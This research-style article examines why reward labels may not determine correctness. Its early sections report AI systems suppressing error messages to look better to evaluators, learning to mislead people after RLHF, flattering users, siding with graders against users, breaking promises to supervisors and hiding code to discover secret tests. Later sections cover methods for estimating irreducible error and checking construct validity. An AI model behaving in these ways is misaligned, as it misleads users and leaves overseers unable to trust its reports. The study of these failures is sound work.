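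In real models, hedges are a weaker signal than in this example. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that people can react strongly to hedges. When a system hedged only its mistakes, acceptance of those mistakes fell from 59% to 34%. When the system hedged based on its own estimate of uncertainty, it also hedged some correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The overall effects of this second kind of hedging were not statistically significant. If they are real, training on people's acceptance would discourage useful hedges along with misplaced ones.

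### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When an assistant works on a computer, the evaluator may not know what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled an evaluator who sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about the full sequence of events s. If G(s) is the true value of those events, the evaluator's estimate of the log's value is

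Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s).

The evaluator compares logs by putting these estimates into the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary RLHF treats the resulting choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns how good events look to the evaluator instead of how good they are.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install two pieces of software and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the errors. Suppose that the installation works half the time and that, using made-up values, a success is worth 10, no attempt 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8. When the log doesn't mention the second piece, the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure.

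| What the assistant does | True average value | Evaluator's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs with errors suppressed | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.8 |

Training would therefore teach the assistant to suppress errors. With these values, it would stop doing so only if the evaluator's suspicion rose above 62.5%. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation* because the assistant's behaviour looks better to the evaluator than the best behaviour would, and the evaluator overestimates its value by more on average. Unlike the strategic deception in the previous section, this doesn't require an intention to mislead.

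An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation leaves no log entry unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces pages of output the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator assumes that no log entry means the assistant skipped the installation, training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

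They prove that if RLHF settles on behaviour that is worse than the best available, at least one of these two problems must be present, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. Let E⁺ be the average overestimate for some behaviour and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the learned behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is really worse, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

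A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each log could build those beliefs into the training. This sometimes recovers the true values, but in other cases even unlimited comparisons are not enough. In the first example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks that 10% of successes involved suppression and values the log at 10. The evaluator would make the same choices whether both kinds of success were worth 10 or a clean success were worth 0 and a suppressed one 100, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 is also 10. An assistant trained on the second set of values would suppress errors whenever it could.

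The comparisons determine the true values, up to a constant, if and only if every other change to the values would alter at least one estimate. Only changes that could arise from adding up rewards for individual steps count. That restriction rules out every alternative in the detailed-logging example, so the true values can be recovered there. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three of four simulated settings, while ordinary training never did. One of those three successes was luck, since the theory allowed other solutions.

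Lang and colleagues also prove that when the true values are recoverable, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But nobody has a table of what a real person would believe after seeing each possible log, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs vary from person to person.

### Annotators who want different things

Evaluators who see everything may still disagree because of facts about themselves that the reward model never receives. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

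Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from an answer that mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of users choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the grant out would be right. Yet every user would make the same choice, so the two cases cannot be told apart from the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. Ratings of how much each answer helped could recover it, if people gave them accurately.

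With more than two answers, a reward model that gives each answer a single score usually cannot match the votes on every pair. If the comparisons cover all pairs equally, the model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, an answer's average probability of beating each of the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.6. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most annotators prefer A. It would score A higher if C had not been included.

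The Borda count is an old voting rule that voters can manipulate. If the 60% dishonestly ranked B last, B's count would drop to 0.4 and A would win. Preference learning does recover the ranking by average value when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each answer instead of one score. They then calculate

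r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[σ²]),

the share of variation in value that the answers themselves account for. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without recording which question the annotators had answered.

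The same combination makes a reward model more vulnerable to prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. In tests by Siththaranjan and colleagues, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness. One version of their method lowered the rate to 13.4% by rating each answer at the low end of the range of scores predicted for it, with little loss in judging helpfulness.

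Their diagnostic depends on disagreement among annotators. If every annotator distrusts the parcel message for the same bad reason, σ² will be small and r² high. The r² values also differ between versions of the method (a second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so r² is better for comparing datasets than for deciding whether a single dataset is good enough.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

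*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human evaluators. It trained small language models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on judgments of such arguments or on general preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge a program.

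| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators also approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, while the share that were correct barely changed. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

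In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The model answering the questions received only the beginning, cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. It could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model's input did not determine whether its answers were correct. When Chandna et al. reran the original set-up, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

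The critics then switched to a newer model, gave both models the full story and let the answering model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They blame the missing text for the original result. But when they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't improve, while the older model or another difference between the setups probably contributed to the original decline.

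In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check long articles either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model's input, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should lack the story. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF but better evidence about training against an undetermined label, which can evidently produce arguments that mislead people as well as the reward model. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, because only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, although a tight limit on program length may have encouraged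 dense code.

### Length, hedging and agreement

Researchers have also tested reward models directly, by changing one feature of an answer and measuring the effect on its score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists preferences for longer answers, for formatting such as lists and emojis, and for agreement with the user. (A later section covers how well such features alone predict people's choices in public datasets.)

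*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced how often the models preferred it to a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, favoured short answers and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. All five also weakly preferred the writing styles of particular language models.

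To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions that each model judged correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The missing facts cannot be the cause, because the reward models could pick out the right answer without the suggestion. They probably learned this habit from annotators, who tend to like answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally explains how training then strengthens the habit, as summarised in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026). If answers that endorse a user's view already tend to receive high rewards, the reward model treats endorsement as a feature of good answers, and RLHF makes it more common.

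Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from unhedged answers, and removed it. The models then penalised hedging less, and still scored direct answers higher when they could identify the correct answer. Similar corrections worked for length but not for agreement, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

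Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant against one of the reward models from the earlier study, with and without a penalty for long answers.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

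The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the assistant became more confident and less accurate. Hedges add words, so penalizing length also discourages hedging. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so a reward model that scores hedged answers lower doesn't always make an assistant overconfident.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot detect this problem. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, which differ only in the model that training starts from. The correction works cleanly in the first case, works with side effects in the second, shifts the bias to another feature in the third and overcorrects in the fourth. Every score on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true value of each answer. Comparing answers from assistants trained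 with and without the correction does distinguish the cases, but only for features that someone thought to measure. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it worked.

The problem is still current. *BiasReducer* (2026), from September, evaluates reward models for preferences for length, agreement and assertive language that doesn't reflect correctness.

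### Siding with the grader

An assistant could exploit each of these biases separately, through habits such as leaving out hedges. It could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, this strategy produces the same behaviour as doing what the developer wants, just as the asterisk detector and the oracle gave the same labels.

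Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

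They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and (as a control) EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

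In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | When the grader rewarded honesty |
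|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it was given any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest, even though the documents also described leaders who wanted the task finished.

Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better and found that this didn't explain the trend. But the results come from one training run and don't show how the released o3 behaves. The size of the effect also varies between models. Training that taught models to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in one open model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

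### Rewards that a program can check

One response is to replace the reward model with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on it. The program supplies the fact missing from the confident-wording example, which is whether the answer is correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, removing "I think" doesn't change it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of their proxies, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

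The program supplies only what it checks, however. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task was also checkable, but two simple tests left out most of what makes a program correct. A fuller set of tests still omits whether the code is readable and whether it does what the user had in mind. Models may also attack the checker itself. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. They suspect that training on outcomes is the main reason models come to follow their graders. (The experiments with random rewards are a reminder that a higher score after such training doesn't prove that the checker taught the model anything.)

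An ordinary checker also gives a model no reason to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) therefore uses as a training reward the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, which penalizes wrong answers. This gives the model a reason to abstain when it is uncertain, but the reward still requires an answer key, and nobody has one for whether a customer is honest or whether advice will harm a particular reader.

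### Judges with tools and the full record

When there is no answer key, a developer can fill in some of the facts the judge is missing by providing the source text, the commands an assistant ran or a search engine. In the installation example, a judge who sees every command knows when the assistant has suppressed errors, so hiding them no longer helps the assistant. The rise from 49% to 72% in the critics' rerun suggests how much the full record can help, although the answering model received the story too.

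A judge with access to the record may still miss the relevant part. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole story but only three minutes to use it. Those who judged programs could run the code and write their own tests, but they accepted more wrong programs after RLHF. A judge model could read faster and run more tests, but its checks would have the same weakness if an assistant could learn to predict them.

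Even a complete log leaves out some facts. It can show that an assistant hid an error, but not what the assistant believed at the time, which is why deception labels are so hard to obtain. It also doesn't show which users would benefit from reading about a grant, so a developer has to record who made each judgment and what question they were answering. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators ask the assistant about anything they cannot see, but its answers would help only if the evaluators could establish that those answers reflect what the model has learned.

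### Debate

In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may learn about a hidden error or an invented quotation without searching the whole record. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work on debate to defend withholding the story from their reward model. Their critics reply that the judges in that work had other sources of information, whereas the reward model received one argument and had nothing to check it against. An opponent who could quote the story would have given the reward model some of the missing information.

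Debate can only bring out facts that at least one debater has and the judge can verify or reasonably trust. It also doesn't settle whose interests should count for more when annotators want different things, as they do about the grant. For the parcel message, both debaters would see only the sentence the judge sees. One could argue that the customer sounds sincere and the other that the excuse is common. A reward based on the judge's verdict would train both to be persuasive about something neither knows.

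## Testing whether the input contains the answer

Neither debater could learn from the sentence whether the customer posted the parcel, and a developer could discover that the sentence lacks this information before training either debater. Few tools help developers check for such gaps. Guerdan and colleagues point out that data-science toolkits often become useful only after someone has chosen the label. The simplest check needs only pen and paper, while the others need expert time, a labelled dataset or research into the label.

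### Building two cases with the same input

The first step is to write down how the construct would leave a trace in the input. A broken arm leaves a trace that the patient cannot prevent. The break moves the bone, the bone blocks the X-rays, and the gap appears in the image. A customer who lies about sending a parcel knows that it never went out, decides to claim otherwise, and chooses some words. Those words may contain no trace of the lie, because a liar can choose the words an honest customer would use.

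One test is to try to build two cases that share the whole input but have different correct labels. Bowyer and colleagues did this with photos of one person taken a day apart, before and after a crime. One such pair proves that the input does not determine the label, so no model can be right about every case. The pair also shows what information is missing. For example, if two customers differ only in a post-office receipt, adding receipts to the input would distinguish them.

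A single pair doesn't show how much error to expect. If a share q of cases have inputs that fit either of two labels, the irreducible error is at most q/2, because choosing the likelier label is right at least half the time. For example, one writer might draw a stroke as a 1 and another might draw the same stroke as a 7. Such strokes must be rare in MNIST, a classic dataset of handwritten digits, because current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025).

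Researchers can estimate how common the problem is by drawing cases at random and trying to build a plausible twin for each, with the same input but the other label. Risse and colleagues did this for functions labelled "secure". This gives the share of inputs for which the other label is possible, but the error rate depends on how probable that label is. A function that is safe in 999 of every 1,000 programs that use it has a twin, but "secure" is nearly always the right answer.

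Failing to find two matching inputs with different labels proves little, since the right example may not have occurred to anyone. Image pairs can also be misleading, because two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, and "the same input" usually means that people cannot see a relevant difference. An eye doctor might have offered photographs of a man's and a woman's retina as such a pair, but a neural network would have told them apart.

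### Showing experts only the input

The next test takes a few days of expert time. Experts label perhaps 200 cases drawn at random. They see exactly what the model would receive, with the same cropping and the same missing fields, and may answer "cannot tell". They then label the same cases again with added context, such as the receipts or the rest of the program.

| First answer | Answer with context | Likely explanation |
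|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell | A verdict | The context supplied a missing fact |
| A verdict | The opposite verdict | The first answer was a guess or relied on a proxy |
| Cannot tell | Cannot tell | The context lacks the fact too |
| A verdict | The same verdict | The input was enough, or the guess was lucky |

Lucky guesses can make the input seem more informative than it is. An expert who calls every parcel message honest will keep 70% of those verdicts after seeing the receipts. The share of unchanged verdicts is therefore meaningful only when compared with the share a constant answer would achieve. People may also defend a verdict they have already given, so it is safer, though more expensive, to show the context to a second group of experts and compare the two groups' verdicts.

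Finding out what the original labellers saw also helps. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether language models can judge a research idea before anyone works on it. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled each with the reviewers' scores for soundness. But the reviewers had read the finished papers, so some scores may depend on experiments that a proposal could not describe. Ho and colleagues checked the proposals against the papers and claim to measure only the soundness that a reader could recover from a proposal. Asking new reviewers to score the proposals first and the papers afterwards would show how much the missing results affect the scores.

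Expert review can mislead in both directions. Experts may say they cannot tell when the input does contain the answer, as radiologists would have said about race in X-rays, which networks identify correctly nearly every time. Experts may also be confident because they share a stereotype, even when the input does not contain the answer. If an expert's verdict changes, that shows this expert could not read the answer from the input, though a model still might. The change is still direct evidence against any labels that similar experts wrote from the input alone.

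### What a human ceiling measures

Developers often compare a model with a *human ceiling*, the score that people reach on the same task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows that this number takes a lot of work to produce and that readers could easily misread it. The task is to pick which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The paper estimates that other researchers would answer 77% correctly, while the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, got 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

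To build the test, Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

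| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

For a typical pair of proposals, two experts agreed about half the time, as expected by chance. The finished test contains only 92 pairs that meet the conditions in the last row, and in most of them the two proposals answer different questions. The 77% is therefore a ceiling for pairs on which at least one researcher had a firm opinion, and it is weak evidence about proposals in general.

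The number also depends on how it was measured. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion pair and compared the two. The more usual method, comparing two scores from the same person, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. More time might raise either figure. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that researchers spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion.

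A model could also score above the human ceiling. If a share η of researchers prefer the more popular proposal in every pair, two researchers picked at random agree with probability η² + (1 − η)², which is 0.77 when η is about 0.87. A model that always picked the more popular proposal would match a random researcher 87% of the time, ten points above the ceiling. The 87% figure is only a rough estimate for TASTE, because its labels come from unusually confident researchers.

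Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. These reasons are more useful than the ceiling for judging a label. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and a second reading removes that noise. In 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work, which a developer could add to the input. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and only future experiments can settle those. In 21% the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, so more facts might not have led them to agree.

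Models and researchers read the same proposals, so missing text cannot explain why the models did worse. The models seem to have done worse partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A model that matched every researcher's preference would still have learned only what these researchers like. Learning whether the preferred proposals lead to better research would require a separate label, which nobody has recorded.

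### Duplicates and nearest neighbours

A developer can estimate the irreducible error from a labelled dataset. The simplest method is to group identical inputs and count the labels that differ from the most common label in their group. If a dataset of 10,000 messages contains 90 such labels, no rule that uses only the message can get more than 9,910 right.

Identical inputs can have conflicting labels because of clerical errors as well as hidden context, so someone should check the conflicting cases against the full record. If the corrected labels agree, the problem was noise. Duplicates also differ from other cases, because short, common sentences repeat more often than long ones, which may contain more evidence.

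Most inputs have no duplicate, but each has a *nearest neighbour*, the most similar other input in the dataset. R_NN is the error rate of predicting each input's label by copying its neighbour's. In a very large dataset, the neighbour is almost identical to the input, so their labels differ with probability 2η(1 − η), where η is again the share of positive labels at that input.

Let m be the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is the unavoidable error at that input. Then 2η(1 − η) equals 2m(1 − m), and the average of m over all inputs is the irreducible error, R\*. The curve 2m(1 − m) bends downwards, so its average is at most its value at the average m:

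R_NN ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*).

Solving for R\* gives a bound that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967:

R\* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2R_NN)) / 2.

For the parcel messages with random order numbers, copying the nearest label was wrong 42% of the time. The lower bound is therefore (1 − √0.16) / 2, or 0.30, which equals the share of liars. In large samples R\* also cannot exceed R_NN, so someone who knew only the 42% could place the irreducible error between 30% and 42%.

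The formula can be badly wrong when the large-sample condition isn't met. Suppose a dataset contains 300-digit odd numbers, half of them prime, and each number's neighbour is the one closest in size. The neighbour's label doesn't help predict the number's own label, so R_NN is 0.5 and the formula gives an irreducible error of 0.5, which would mean that no model could beat a coin toss. But the digits fully determine whether a number is prime, so the true irreducible error is 0. No realistic dataset contains neighbours close enough for the bound to hold here. Photographs can have a milder form of the same problem, since two pictures with similar pixels may show different things.

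### Estimating the error from probabilities

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, avoid comparing inputs at all. Suppose someone can supply the true probability cᵢ of a positive label for each of n cases, which researchers call a *soft label*. The irreducible error is then approximately the average of

min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ).

With 1,000 cases, this average has at least a 95% chance of being within 2.2 percentage points of the true value. The method doesn't use the inputs, so a hospital could apply it to doctors' stated confidence without storing anything about the patients.

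True probabilities are rarely available, so people usually estimate each one from a few ordinary labels, which makes the irreducible error look too small. For example, the senders of a message might be honest 70% of the time, but the probability c would be estimated from the labels of only a few of them.

| Labels per message | Average estimate of the irreducible error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
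| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 |

Ushio and colleagues prove that estimates of this kind are too low on average, and that the shortfall shrinks quickly when most cases are clear-cut. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per photograph, they calculate that the average shortfall is at most 0.28 percentage points.

The table assumes that each label comes from a sender who knows the truth. Votes from readers instead measure how much readers disagree. If every reader distrusts the message, each c is 0 and so is the estimated error, even though every model must be wrong about at least 30% of the senders.

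A related case is the image classifier that beat the minimum error estimated from people's votes on the shrunken CIFAR-10 photographs. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that it had overfitted to the test photographs, but it also beat the estimate on a newly collected set. When they scored it against labels drawn from the votes, its error rose to about the estimated minimum or slightly above. The estimate was therefore roughly right for labels drawn from the votes but too high for the original labels.

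The confidence that doctors or language models state may also be consistently too high or too low. Ushio and colleagues correct it with *isotonic calibration*. They sort the cases by confidence, then replace the confidence values with the never-decreasing sequence that best fits one true label per case. This works if the original confidence ranked the cases correctly.

To estimate the irreducible error accurately, the predicted probabilities must rank inputs correctly as well as be calibrated. For example, if two classes are equally common, a predictor that outputs 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but the formula gives an error of 0.5 even if the input fully determines the class. In large samples, calibrated probabilities can overestimate the irreducible error but cannot underestimate it.

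### Usable information

A label may be present in the input but out of a model's reach. Encrypting a film review removes none of its information about whether the reviewer liked the film, since anyone with the key can recover the text, but a language model can no longer classify it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a family of models V:

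I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The first term is the lowest cross-entropy that any model in the family V can reach without the input, and the second is the lowest that any can reach with the input. If V contained every possible function, the second term would be the conditional entropy from the first section. For a real family of models, processing the input can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

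Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turn this into a practical test. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the inputs and labels, and another on the labels with an empty input. They estimate the usable information by subtracting the first copy's average loss on held-out cases from the second's. For the 100 identical parcel messages, both copies would have a loss of 0.88 bits, so the usable information would be 0. Training for too long lowers the estimate, because an overfitted model assigns less probability to the correct labels long before its accuracy falls.

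The same two models, g without the input and g′ with it, give a score for each case:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′(y given x) − log₂ g(y).

PVI stands for *pointwise V-information*. Suppose the model without the input gives "honest" a probability of 0.7, and a more informative message raises it to 0.9. If the recorded label is "honest", the score is log₂(0.9/0.7), or 0.36 bits. If it is "deceptive", the score is log₂(0.1/0.3), or −1.58 bits, because the message moved the model away from the recorded label. Cases with very negative scores are worth checking by hand. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences in a grammar dataset were mislabeled.

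A low score means that this model, after this training, got little information from the input, and a better model might get more. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) goes too far in interpreting a low score as a sign that the input contains little information, as the encrypted review shows.

Failure by many models is stronger evidence of a limit on predictability than failure by one, but it doesn't establish that limit. In the Future of Families study, 160 teams tried to predict children's outcomes, and all did poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka set two conditions for treating such a result as a limit. First, the models must be varied enough and the data plentiful enough for the best model to be close to optimal. Second, the poor scores must not come from unmeasured features or a badly defined target. The study met neither condition fully, since it had only 4,242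 families for its thousands of features, and interviews had turned up facts it hadn't measured. Other outcomes have proved more predictable. One group of researchers predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties with a score of 0.53, while the best model for children's grades scored 0.19 on the same scale.

### Why a low estimated error does not show validity

All of these statistics use the recorded labels, so they cannot distinguish the construct from a proxy. The table shows them for the shop's two datasets of 100 messages, with and without the row of asterisks that appeared above every deceptive message.

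| | Without asterisks | With asterisks |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of identical inputs with conflicting labels | 42% | 0% |
| Nearest-neighbour error, in a large sample | 42% | 0% |
| Average of min(c, 1 − c) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Usable information, in bits | 0 | 0.88 |

The second column shows the best possible results, and the asterisks contain no information about honesty. Conflicting labels on identical inputs can show that the input doesn't determine the recorded label. A low estimated error isn't evidence that the label is valid, because every proxy also lowers the error.

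Real datasets have the same problem. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.649 bits of usable information in a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A list of offensive words alone supplied 0.563 bits. Some of that is legitimate, since hate speech often contains such words, but a model could do well on this dataset without recognising any politely worded hatred.

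An input can predict a label well even if the label doesn't measure what its name suggests. Ishida and colleagues estimated the irreducible error of ICLR's decisions to accept or reject papers at between 6.8% and 9.6%, depending on the year. They treated each decision as a random draw whose probability depends on the reviewers' scores. Ushio and colleagues, who extended the data to 2025, describe this error as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. That is true only if the conference's decisions correctly separate good papers from bad. The people who make the decisions read the scores first, so the scores would predict the decisions just as well if everyone involved judged papers by fashion rather than quality.

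### Asking what the label measures

Finding out whether a label measures what it is meant to measure requires evidence from outside the dataset. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of construct validity. The table applies them to the shop's rule that a message is "deceptive" if no parcel arrives within fourteen days.

| Kind of validity | What to ask about the rule |
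|---|---|
| Face | Does it look sensible to people who handle returns? |
| Content | Does it cover the whole construct, including lies about what was in the parcel? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other evidence of lying, such as confessions or forged receipts? |
| Discriminant | Is it distinct from things that are not lying, such as slow post in rural areas? |
| Predictive | Do customers it marks as deceptive turn out to commit fraud later? |
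| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers would expect, such as more lies when the refund is larger? |
| Consequential | What happens if the shop acts on it? |

The rule has trouble with several of the other questions. It misses a liar who posts an empty box, which psychologists call *construct underrepresentation*. It also marks honest people as liars when the post loses a parcel, which is *construct irrelevance*. If the shop uses the rule to refuse refunds, honest customers in areas with bad post will be denied money they are owed, and liars will learn to post empty boxes.

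These faults can go unnoticed when the label is easy to predict. Guerdan and colleagues mention models that predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needs. Past bills may predict future bills very well, but someone who cannot afford a doctor can have low bills and serious needs. Comparing the label with clinicians' assessments of need would test convergent validity, and checking whether it varies with income among equally ill patients would test discriminant validity.

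Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of a conclusion rather than of a dataset. The shop's labels may be good enough to forecast how many parcels will arrive next week. They give weaker support for a conclusion about how many customers lie, and almost none for one about a particular customer. Each further conclusion needs its own assumptions, and one false assumption is enough to undermine it. The shop only has to defend the conclusion it will act on, which makes the work more manageable.

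### Items with several defensible ratings

Sometimes the input contains every relevant fact and the label is still undetermined, because the question has more than one good answer. Measurement researchers call this *rating indeterminacy*. A photograph of a dog on a desk fits both "dog" and "desk", but a dataset with one label per image can include only one. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the images in ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, have several plausible labels.

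Allowing only one correct label per image makes the irreducible error look larger. If 20% of images had two equally good labels and the dataset recorded one of them at random, a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on 10% of all images. Neither higher-resolution images nor a better model would reduce this error.

ImageNet's organisers let a model make five guesses per image, which distorts the scoring. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct, while a list of plausible guesses that includes two other kinds of schnauzer but omits the miniature counts as wrong.

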